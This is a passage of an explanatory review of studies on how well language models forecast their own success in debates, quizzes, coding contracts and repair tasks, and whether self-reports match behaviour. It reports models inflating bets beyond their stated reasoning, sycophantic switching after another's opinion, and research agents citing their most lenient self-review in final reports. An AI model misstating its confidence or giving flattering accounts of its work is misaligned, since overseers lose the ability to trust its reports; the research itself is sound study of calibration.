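The models had to argue that their side was right, and they may have stayed in that role when they placed their bets. The instructions encouraged this by giving them a rebuttal outline with headings such as "Why We Prevail". When a model placed its second bet, its context included the case it had just written for its own victory.

The best test of this would be to have a model with no side in the debate read the same speeches and forecast the winner after each round. If its forecasts for the two sides added up to about 100%, the role would be the cause. Prasad and Nguyen didn't include such a condition, so their study doesn't rule out this explanation. But the bets are poor forecasts even if the role explains them, and an agent asked about its chances in the middle of a negotiation or a dispute is also arguing for a side.

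The models may also have read the question as a request for resolve, or as a game. The researchers asked for bets and told the models to think of them as dollar amounts. The instructions for a later analysis describe a payout rule, under which each debater starts with 100 tokens, a winner receives its own bet and its opponent's, and a loser forfeits its bet. This rule doesn't reward honesty. Let p be the chance of winning, b the debater's own bet and c the opponent's bet. If the winner gets its own bet back and takes the opponent's, the expected gain is

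p · c − (1 − p) · b,

which is highest when b is 0. If the winner keeps its stake and gains both amounts on top, the expected gain is

p · (b + c) − (1 − p) · b = p · c + (2p − 1) · b,

which is highest at a bet of 100 for anyone with a chance above 50%, and at 0 for anyone below. On neither reading does it pay to bet one's actual chance of winning.

The speech instructions that Prasad and Nguyen publish don't mention this rule, so it is unclear how many models were told about it. At least one responded as if it had been, writing that its copy would surely bet high, so it should bet the maximum too. Most models evidently didn't use this strategy, because their bets clustered between about 60 and 90 and rarely went to either extreme.

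Making the bets visible to both sides should have shown whether the models were bluffing, but the result is unclear because the paper is inconsistent about the prompt. The results label the prompt as leaving out the 50% chance, but the prompt in the appendix includes it. If the label is right, the public bets were almost the same as the comparable private ones, which would be good evidence against bluffing. If the appendix is right, the proper comparison is with the private debates that had the same sentence, where opening bets averaged 50.0%. Making the bets public would then have raised them by more than 13 points, as expected if the models were bluffing.

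### What the private reasoning showed

Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each bet with the private reasoning next to it. In debates between copies of the same model, where bets were private and no odds were stated, it judged that 86% of the bets matched the reasoning and 12% were higher than the reasoning suggested. In debates between different models, where the bets were highest, it judged only 3% to be higher.

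Some of the mismatches were deliberate. One model called its debate very close and then bet above 50 "in order to show how confident I am". Prasad and Nguyen take such cases as a warning that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

Cases like these are too rare to explain the overconfidence, although the warning is fair. Even if all of the 12% had been 30 points too high, they would have raised the average by less than 4 points, but the bets in those debates were 14 to 25 points too high. Usually the reasoning itself was overconfident. The comparison is rough because at most about half of the reasoning contained a number, and Gemini had to estimate the missing numbers from the wording.

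### Prompts that slowed the rise

Telling the models to consider why the opponent could win cut the rise from 11.1 points to 3.1. This suggests that the rise came partly from the models leaving out the opponent's case when they placed their bets, although they had just read it.

But the bets started slightly higher with the instruction than without it, and ended 20 points above 50%. Models that believed they faced a highly skilled debater started at 63.9%, when they should, if anything, have started below 50%. None of these prompts made the average bet fall during a debate.

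People are overconfident at the start of a debate too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which US college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The debaters' estimates varied much more than the models', so some debaters must have put their chance below 50%, which hardly any models did in the main debates.

### Debates with a correct answer

More recent work on debate measures how confident models are in an answer that researchers can check against a key. This is also a forecast of success, but it differs from the chance of winning because two debaters' chances must add up to 100%, whereas a model that defends a correct answer against a bad argument has no reason to become less confident.

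*CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their answers after criticism didn't lower their confidence, and some were probably right not to. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a first speaker that had been more than 90% confident in a wrong answer.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' second-round confidence in a debate correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but only at 0.10 with whether they were correct. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct about 58% of the time, less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence. Discrimination, or how well confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones, improved slightly between the rounds, from 0.54 to 0.61.

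*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used models as judges, which had no side to defend. In one group of Gemma judges, accuracy fell from 61.5% before the debate to 28.4% after it, while average confidence went from 93.8% to 94.3%. Defending a side therefore can't be the only reason confidence fails to fall. Gemma's confidence was already near the maximum and stayed there, so the result doesn't show that judges' confidence climbs the way the debaters' bets did.

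### The Pictionary study

Researchers can count exactly how badly a model did on a test with an answer key, whereas debaters have to work out from the speeches whether they are losing. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues had 164 people and two chatbots play a game like Pictionary, guessing what quick hand-drawn sketches showed. The chatbots were ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both long since superseded. Each played 30 times in May and June 2024.

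The players first guessed five practice sketches and learned the correct answers. They then predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right, guessed those 20, and afterwards estimated how many they had got right.

| Player | Predicted | Correct | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |

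Gemini got about one sketch in twenty right, then raised its estimate of its score by more than four sketches. ChatGPT-4 played about as well as the human players and predicted its score more accurately before the game, with a typical error of 1.5 sketches compared with their 3.0. In estimates made after the game, its error rose to 3.7 while theirs fell to 2.4.

How bad this is depends on what the models knew. Cash and colleagues gave the players no feedback on the 20 sketches, and Oppenheimer confirms in the Psychonomic Society's podcast interview *The overconfidence of LLMs* that they had none when they made their second estimate. The only new material in Gemini's context was the sketches, its own guesses and the confidence it had stated in each guess. So when Gemini raised its estimate after failing 19 times, it had failed to notice its failures rather than ignored a score it had been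 shown.

The prediction before the game is arguably the clearer error, because Gemini had feedback by then. Cash and colleagues scored only the main round, but if the practice sketches were about as hard, a player that gets 5% right would miss all five nearly 80% of the time. Someone who starts with no idea of the rate (a Beta(1, 1) prior) and then gets 0 out of 5 should expect a rate of 1/7, or about 3 sketches out of 20. Gemini predicted 10. Nobody asked it for an estimate before the practice round, so it is unclear whether the feedback lowered its estimate too little or not at all.

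Gemini's confidence in its individual guesses had a discrimination of 0.74, close to ChatGPT-4's 0.76 and the people's 0.79. Gemini's figure is imprecise because it rests on only about 28 correct guesses in 600, but it suggests that Gemini's answers contained some information about which guesses were better, and that its estimate of the total reflected almost none of it.

### Two trivia tests

The university's press release, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel), reports that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards, which fits the paper's Pictionary game but not its two trivia tests. Cash and colleagues ran the trivia tests between January and March 2025, with 110 people per test and 100 runs per model. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get half of them right. The players again got feedback on a few practice questions but not on the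 rest.

| Test | Player | Predicted | Correct | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 general questions | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |
| 30 questions about a university | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 |
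| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered its estimate both times, which brought it closer to its real score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had predicted too low a score and correctly raised its estimate. The people lowered their estimate in the first test when they should have raised it, and in the end estimated that they had done worse than chance.

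Both Gemini versions again raised their estimates, moving them further from their actual scores. These questions were text, so trouble recognizing drawings does not fully explain the rise in the Pictionary game. ChatGPT-4o barely changed its estimates, although it had overestimated its score by 3 questions in one test and 6 in the other.

Haiku is the only model here that lowered its forecast after a poor performance, and the drop may not reflect anything it noticed about how it did. Its confidence in individual answers hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination of 0.48 in the first test and 0.54 in the second. The averages would look the same if Haiku tended to give lower totals after a task however well it did. Ruling that out would require showing that its estimates fell further in the runs that went worse, but the paper compares only averages.

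An experimenter could learn more by giving the models their scores halfway through. If a model didn't lower its forecast after being told it had scored 1 out of 10, the cause might be a tendency to stick to earlier answers, for example, rather than a failure to detect that it was doing badly. Coding agents work in conditions closer to this test, because they see error messages and failed commands as they go.

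## Do working agents correct their forecasts as a task unfolds?

A coding agent that interpreted its error messages and failed commands well would grow less confident on tasks it will fail and more confident on tasks it will solve.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on this question, using models from 2024 and 2025. All the forecasts are about success, but one experiment also involves conduct because the model decides whether to take on a task.

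### Forecasts before any work

The simplest experiment used the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, each of which asks for a Python function that fits a written description. For each task, the model first estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt, then tried it in a separate conversation. Barkan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning because the model could otherwise work out the whole solution before giving its estimate.

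Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, although the instructions warned that a wrong prediction could have very serious consequences. Most models gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they solved than to the ones they failed, but more capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this than less capable ones. Among Claude models, overconfidence shrank with each step up in capability. Their ability to tell the two kinds of task apart also seemed to improve, but it started low, and most Claude models were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

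### One contract, with numbers

In the contract experiment, the model plays a software contractor. A correct program earns $1 and an incorrect one costs $1. If p is the chance of success, accepting a contract has an expected gain of

p · 1 − (1 − p) · 1 = 2p − 1,

which is positive when p is above 50%. With a reward r and a penalty c, the break-even point is c/(r + c).

Suppose the model puts its chance of success at 80%. It expects to gain 60 cents, so it accepts, which is the right decision given that estimate. But if its real chance is 50%, the contract is worth nothing on average, and if its real chance is 30%, the contract loses an average of 40 cents.

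Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that each model could solve half of them. The expected profit per contract is then

½ · (share of solvable contracts accepted) − ½ · (share of unsolvable contracts accepted).

A model that knew exactly what it could do would earn 50 cents per contract, while one that accepted every contract or chose at random would earn nothing.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) applied the 50% rule mechanically to GPT-4.1's estimates in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a post that preceded the paper. Following the rule meant accepting every contract, which earned nothing. The cut-off that would have earned the most was 97%, with a profit of about 10 cents. GPT-4.1's estimates therefore contained some usable information, but using it meant declining even contracts with an estimated 95% chance of success.

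### Nine contracts in a row

In the full experiment, each model received 512 different sequences of nine contracts. Its earlier decisions, programs, results and total profit stayed in its context. The instructions told it to treat any contract it had accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence. This feedback was much clearer than in the Pictionary game, where nobody told the chatbots their scores.

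Suppose a model starts with an average estimate of 80% and holds it as firmly as if it had seen ten earlier tasks, which is a Beta(8, 2) prior. If it accepts eight contracts and fails four, its average estimate should fall to 12/18, or 67%. A sensible forecaster could therefore still be above 50% at the ninth contract, so the finding that all models stayed overconfident doesn't by itself show that they failed to learn. Hardly moving is harder to defend, because a fall from 80% to 78% after the same results would be right only if the model had held its first estimate as firmly as if it had seen about 110 earlier tasks.

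GPT-4.1's average estimate and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat and its acceptance rate sharply, to about half by the fifth contract, which is the right rate, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

The models that earned more had mostly not become better at telling which contracts they could fulfil. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't improve at this at all. It already had some ability to distinguish solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, but it had been accepting too many contracts to profit from it. To take invented numbers, a model that accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 85% of the unsolvable ones earns 5 cents per contract. If it instead accepts 62% and 38%, it earns 12 cents, although its ability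 to tell the two kinds apart is about the same.

Acceptances fell further than estimates because the models were risk-averse and generally wanted better than 50% odds before accepting. A model that accepts only above 75% treats losing a dollar as three times as bad as gaining one. If many of its estimates are just above that threshold, a small drop puts many of them below it. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* attributed the higher profits to increasing risk aversion. Either way, failure made most of these models more cautious but taught them little about which tasks were beyond them.

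Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions were consistent with their estimates. A single cut-off for each level of past winnings reproduced almost all of the decisions, so a model's stated chance of success was a good guide to whether it would accept. This is some evidence that the estimates matter to the decisions, but it is weaker than it seems because the model gave both in one line, estimate first, and writing the number may have shaped the decision. Also, almost any low cut-off would fit a model that accepts nearly everything.

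The set-up also gives a model results only for the contracts it accepts, so the feedback can correct a model that accepts too many but not one that declines too many.

### Forecasts after every tool call

To study longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that require the agent to repair existing code. Five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, some with reasoning switched on, could make up to 70 tool calls per problem. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem. The researchers told it that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, not whether it succeeded.

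*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) writes the target for such an estimate as

c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t),

where c_t is the confidence at step t, h_t is everything the agent has seen and done up to then, and Y is 1 if it ends up solving the task. Estimates for single tasks should move a lot as evidence comes in, but their average over all tasks should stay at the agent's success rate throughout, just as two debaters' average should stay at 50%.

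For all the Claude Sonnet models, the average estimate was too high at the beginning and rose as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Faulty tests that reject correct repairs could explain some of the overconfidence but not its growth, because they lower the success rate equally at every step. A change in the set of tasks doesn't explain the growth either, because the researchers kept the last estimate of any agent that finished early.

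The Sonnet models' discrimination improved over the early steps and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on those they went on to fail. Suppose the average estimates for these two groups start at 70% and 65%, move to 90% and 70%, and end at 95% and 93%. The gap grows from 5 points to 20 and then shrinks to 2, so the agent can tell the groups apart best in the middle. Several Sonnet models recovered some discrimination when the researchers asked them for one more estimate after they had submitted their work.

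The OpenAI models did better on this measure. Discrimination rose during the work for all of them except GPT-5.1 with reasoning. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning, it was significantly higher after the task than at the first step. Reasoning gave no general advantage, which surprised the researchers.

GPT-4.1 got better at forecasting within a task, though it had learned almost nothing from nine contracts, while the Sonnet models, which learned the most from the contracts, got worse. The difference may be due to feedback. An agent is told explicitly when it has failed a contract, but nobody tells it halfway through a repair that it has misunderstood the problem. It has to infer that from output it is already misinterpreting.

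### Before, during and after

Kaddour and colleagues used harder problems, from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. The table shows the average estimate of success at each point, with discrimination in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
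| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini has the widest gap between estimated and actual success on finished patches, with an average estimate of 77% and a success rate of 22%. Its estimates before starting work were even further off, at 99% for nearly every task.

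All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, when they could see the finished patch. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch didn't noticeably help, which is still surprising because the patch is what passes or fails.

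The agents' average estimates of success fell as they worked. This is little evidence of learning, because the estimates fell about as much on tasks the agent went on to solve as on tasks it went on to fail. Claude's estimates dropped by 46 points on its successes and 38 on its failures, so its doubts were, if anything, slightly misleading. That difference is barely significant, and Kaddour and colleagues found nothing similar in the other two models. By the third checkpoint, Claude's average estimate had gone from too high to 10 points too low.

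The fall that Kaddour and colleagues found may not contradict the rise that Barkan and colleagues found in Claude models, because the two studies asked different questions. Barkan and colleagues had the working agent forecast its own success after each call. Kaddour and colleagues had an assessor built on the same model look at a partial attempt, and prompted it to consider signs of confusion. An assessor looking for confusion will find more of it in a longer record.

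After the work ends, Claude's average estimate jumps from 17% to 61%. At this point the reviewer sees the task and the patch, but not the false starts that led to it. That probably explains much of the jump, so a developer could get a lower or higher estimate for the same attempt by choosing which part of the record to show.

### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered all three models' estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, as described earlier, the drop was about the same on working and failed patches. The other two models showed some sign of real improvement, because their estimates fell more on failed patches than on working ones. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

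Prompting a reviewer to hunt for bugs can improve its estimate, as it did for a patch to the Open Library website. The patch was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results, but it failed. It added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the surrounding code and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

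The bug hunt cost 52 cents per patch instead of 23. It reduced the share of failed patches that got an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%, so a team that accepted every patch at that threshold would still accept almost half of the bad ones.

The overconfidence doesn't seem to come from models favouring their own work. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches were better across the full set of tasks, so both models may simply have recognised the better work.

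### How more information can make an estimate worse

Extra information can make a particular forecast worse, but it should not make forecasts worse on average if the forecaster weighs evidence correctly. When forecasts do get worse on average, the forecaster is misjudging the new information.

A finished patch is easy to misjudge. Language models are very good at producing code that looks right, so looking right says little about whether it works. Suppose that 25% of an agent's patches work, and that a patch looks right in 95% of the cases where it works and in 80% of the cases where it fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a right-looking patch works is

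(0.25 · 0.95) / (0.25 · 0.95 + 0.75 · 0.80) ≈ 28%.

Seeing that the patch looks right should raise the estimate by 3 points. If the reviewer instead assumes that only 10% of failed patches look right, the same calculation gives 76%. That answer is far worse than the estimate of someone who knows only the 25% base rate, even though the reviewer has seen more. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to Gemini's.

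Kaddour and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which an agent had to add support for a new dark-mode setting to the qutebrowser web browser. Before the work, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success because it couldn't look up the exact name that the underlying browser engine used for the setting. After the work, the reviewer saw a tidy implementation, judged the logic sound and put the chance at 82%. The patch failed. Nothing in it had resolved the doubt about the setting's name, which the reviewer had stopped considering.

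Accurate information can also go out of date quickly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions by searching the web, and asked for a confidence score at every step. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. On the next step it found the right man and its confidence rose to 85%, so stopping it when its confidence was lowest would have ended the search one step too early.

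The low scores were reasonable for unproductive searches, but the agent dropped those searches. Such changes of direction were common, at 8.5 per run on the hardest-to-search questions. An agent's confidence barely correlated with its eventual success before its last change of direction (below 0.15), but the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Halfway through a run, discrimination was at most 0.60.

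At the end, it was 0.85, far better than any result in the coding studies. Confidence finished 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points below that average when it was wrong. These agents corrected their forecasts in the right direction, but only once they had an answer. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence score to decide whether to start over, which worked better in their tests than interrupting a run.

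The kind of task probably matters. A research agent can check a candidate against every clue in the question, whereas a coding agent can't see the tests its patch must pass. The 0.85 may also slightly overstate the agents' foresight. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns that a score pooled over many tasks mixes foresight about a particular attempt with a general sense of which tasks are hard. An agent that only knew which questions were obscure would get some credit too.

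An agent can also judge its own work fairly accurately and then not act on that judgment. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a research paper. One paper went through ten rounds of self-review without being accepted. The self-reviews were milder than the human experts' reviews but raised many of the same problems. The agents mostly left these problems unfixed, continued with unpromising ideas, and cited their most lenient review tool in their final reports.

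### The opposite error

Newer models may underestimate their general abilities. In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Their estimates were too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave about the same number as Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. This is an informal blog post that its author labels "Quick experimental results", so it deserves much less weight than the studies above.

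Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from models working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date. This inference is sound, but an outsider could make it too, and it doesn't use the results of the model's own tests.

Variengien suggests that models form their picture of themselves from what their training text says about older models, and hardly at all from the many hard tasks they solved during training, which would explain the low guesses. The models may instead be misjudging the index, since a model that has never read the latest scores will place the top of the scale too low, however well it knows its own abilities. Asking models to predict their results on specific tasks, before and after the self-testing,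 would distinguish these explanations.

A more formal study, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026), also found understatement, but of knowledge instead of skill. It tested models on dated facts such as past stock prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 got 76% right but claimed to know only 38%. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, compared with about 27% expected by chance. If these figures all cover the same facts, it must have been right on nearly every fact it did claim to know, so its claims were good at picking out the facts it was more likely to get right but understated how many it knew. Some models also overstated their knowledge, claiming to know facts from up to seven quarters past the point where their measured knowledge ended.

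GPT-4.1 after its failed contracts and the models in Variengien's self-tests made opposite errors, and in both cases a fresh record of their own performance hardly changed their estimates. A developer can't correct for this by measuring the bias once and subtracting it, because the direction of the error varies even within one model. Results from finished patches would suggest taking 34 points off Claude Opus 4.5's estimates, but doing so at the third checkpoint would turn its estimate of 17%, which was already too low, into a negative number.

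## Can wording, persona or steering change the estimate without changing the conduct?

A model's estimate hardly changes when it is given a fresh record of its own results, but it can change a lot when the question is reworded. For example, Blandfort and Pawar's models gave lower rates of harmful conduct for "you" than for AI agents in general. To tell whether such a shift is a mistake, researchers have to change the context or the model's internal state, then measure both what the model reports and what it does.

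### Estimating with and without answering

The simplest case is a model's estimate of its own success. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave science questions in sets of ten to Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released in 2024. In one version, the model answered the questions and estimated in the same reply how many it had got right. In the other, it estimated how many it could answer without answering them, and gave its answers in response to a separate prompt.

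These are some of Claude 3 Sonnet's results. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Questions | Accuracy, answering and estimating together | Calibration error | Accuracy, estimating separately | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert physics | 24% | 65 | 27% | 17 |
| College physics | 50% | 45 | 51% | 2 |
| College biology | 91% | 8 | 89% | 17 |

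The change of wording cut the error in the estimates by 48 points on expert physics, while accuracy hardly changed. But the error grew on college biology, where Claude got nine out of ten questions right. Leaving out the answers seems mostly to have lowered the estimates on easy and hard questions alike, much as telling patch reviewers to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates. Only GPT-4o's estimates tracked the difficulty of the questions more closely than before.

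Xu and colleagues suggest that producing the answers leaves a model less able to judge them, but they didn't test this. Alternatively, a model may grow more confident once it has a set of plausible answers, as the coding agents did with their finished patches.

### Playing an expert

Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer and estimate as an expert in the subject, as a layman, or as a randomly chosen person. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama and Claude also gave lower estimates when playing a woman than when playing a man, and lower estimates when playing someone under 25 or over 54 than when playing someone aged 25 to 54. GPT-4o's estimates barely varied with sex or age.

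The layman's low estimate may not be an error, because the instruction doesn't specify whose score the model should forecast. The model might correctly predict that a layman would do badly, and then fail to stay in the role when it answers the questions.

This defence doesn't help someone who starts a prompt with "you are an expert chemist" hoping for better answers. They get higher stated confidence with the same accuracy. But all three models are more than two years old, so the sizes of these shifts may be quite different today.

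### A questionnaire about one intention

A persona can't add to a model's knowledge, but it could easily change its conduct. Kocielnik and colleagues tested the link between self-reports and conduct in eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

The study compared two kinds of questionnaire. One was a standard Big Five personality test with 44 general statements. The other was based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people act on intentions, and that they form those intentions based on whether they think the action is good, whether they feel others expect it of them, and whether they think they can do it. Each statement in the second questionnaire names a particular action in a particular setting, like the earlier one about flipping cards carefully, whereas a Big Five statement might only describe someone as cautious. The models rated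 the intention statements from 1 to 7.

In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while broad traits rarely correlate with it above 0.20. A weak link between a model's Big Five scores and its conduct might therefore be due to the test rather than the model.

There were four tasks:

- In a card game, the model chose how many of up to 32 cards to flip, with rewards on some and penalties on others.
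- In the sycophancy task, it answered 52 moral dilemmas, saw someone else's conflicting opinion on each, and answered again. The measure was how often it switched.
- In what the researchers call the honesty task, it rated its confidence in 30 factual answers and rated it again on review. This concerns how a model handles confidence, not whether it lies.
- The implicit bias task measured how strongly it paired social groups with stereotyped words.

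For each task, the researchers wrote two opposing versions of the intention statements, such as playing for gains versus avoiding losses, or keeping one's own judgement versus deferring when unsure. Each model answered both versions under 27 combinations of settings, giving 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per task. A positive correlation means that the model followed a policy more closely when it had endorsed that policy more strongly.

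| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | How well behaviour in one arrangement matched the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ("honesty") | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the first three tasks averaged +0.40, which is within the range that studies of people report. The best Big Five traits reached only +0.06 to +0.07 on the same tasks, and none of these figures was reliably different from zero. Noisy answers don't explain this failure, because when the models played characters, their answers to related Big Five statements agreed with each other about as well as people's do.

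The average also combines models with very different scores. In the same conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged +0.75 across all tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53.

### How human is the human level?

The comparison with people is loose. Psychologists usually correlate intention and behaviour across many people who answered the same questions, whereas these 54 pairs come from one model, half concerning one policy and half its opposite. In every task except the card game, the points form two clumps, one for each policy. A high correlation in those tasks mostly means that the model endorsed one policy more than the other and also followed it more. This is real agreement, but it is closer to one comparison repeated 27 times than to evidence that a slightly higher rating predicts slightly different conduct.

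For each combination of settings, Kocielnik and colleagues compared the difference between the model's ratings of the two policies with the difference in its behaviour. In the card game the correlation rose to +0.46, so models flipped more cards in the settings where their ratings more strongly favoured playing for gains. In the sycophancy task it was −0.02. The check doesn't work for the confidence task, because its two policies aren't opposites. The card game therefore has the best evidence of a graded link between a model's ratings and its behaviour, although it looks like the weakest of the three tasks in the main results.

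### Why the sycophancy result disappeared

In both arrangements, the models filled in the questionnaire before they saw the task. Splitting the conversation therefore changed the context of the behaviour but not of the self-report, because the models then did the task without their earlier answers in the conversation.

How often the models switched to the other person's view depended heavily on the questionnaire. They switched in 0% of the dilemmas after a questionnaire about independent judgement, 43% after one about deferring when unsure, and 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 went from almost never switching to switching at least three quarters of the time.

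So the questions worked as instructions. The models endorsed independence only about 0.9 standard deviations more than deference, but their behaviour after the two questionnaires differed by 7.5 standard deviations. If an auditor asked a model about sycophancy and then tested for it in the same conversation, the model's behaviour would match its answers, but it would still give in to users who never asked those questions.

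Even the Big Five test, which doesn't mention dilemmas or deferring, lowered the switching rate to 17%. It also raised the average number of cards flipped from 8.9 to 13.2, so a questionnaire doesn't always make a model behave more carefully. These results make it more plausible that the promises Kang and colleagues collected helped their agents keep to the rules, though the tasks are very different.

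### What survived the separation

In the confidence task, most of the agreement remained in separate conversations, but a few models accounted for it. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations between +0.86 and +0.97, while seven of the other eight models had correlations of +0.15 or below. When results were pooled over all tasks, only Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 still showed reliable agreement. Qwen3-235B's pooled correlation fell from +0.72 to −0.14, despite its near-perfect result on confidence.

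The implicit bias result held up, but in the opposite direction from what was expected. The models that said they intended to sort words without bias then gave stereotyped pairings. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it.

A simpler explanation also fits the result. The models' pairings were nearly the same whatever the questionnaire had said, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two arrangements. If a model always produces stereotyped pairings and always prefers the fair-minded policy to the intuitive one, it will always endorse the policy it doesn't follow, and the correlation will be strongly negative without any effort or backfiring. In that case, the result shows that stated intentions did not affect this behaviour, and inverting them would not help predict when the bias gets worse.

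### Personas steady the answers

If a model's answers differ between conversations because each one brings out a slightly different character, keeping the character the same should reduce the differences. The researchers gave the models 30 short descriptions of characters to adopt, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a technologically inept older judge.

Self-reports became more repeatable with a persona. The correlation between a model's intention ratings in two separate runs rose from 0.53 to 0.67. For openness, one of the Big Five traits, it rose from 0.01 to 0.61, so the small variations in a model's openness score without a persona were noise.

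Behaviour didn't start to match these steadier answers. In separate conversations, agreement between the two on sycophancy went from −0.07 to +0.09, still close to zero, and agreement on confidence fell from +0.53 to +0.38. Agreement on the card game and the bias task barely changed. None of the nine models that had lacked agreement gained it, and the two that had it lost some.

A company that gives its assistant a name and a temperament may find that the assistant describes itself the same way whenever anyone asks. This consistency shows that the assistant has adopted the description, but it is no evidence that the assistant will act in character when a user pushes back.

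### Steering, step by step

In experiments with prompts, the model may be in a different state when it reads a questionnaire than when it reads a card game, because the two texts are very different. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to address this by making the same change inside the model during both tasks.

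They used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activations to change what it says or does. As a model processes text, each layer of the network passes on a long list of numbers, its activations, and the next layer adds to them. One way to find a direction for risk-taking is to:

1. Feed the model texts that express risk-seeking and texts that express caution, and record the activations at the end of each.
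2. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is the direction d.
3. While the model answers a questionnaire or plays a game, change its activations h in the middle layers to

h + α · σ · d,

where σ is how much activations normally vary along d, and α is the dose.

4. Repeat with −α, and take the difference between the two outcomes as the effect of the direction.

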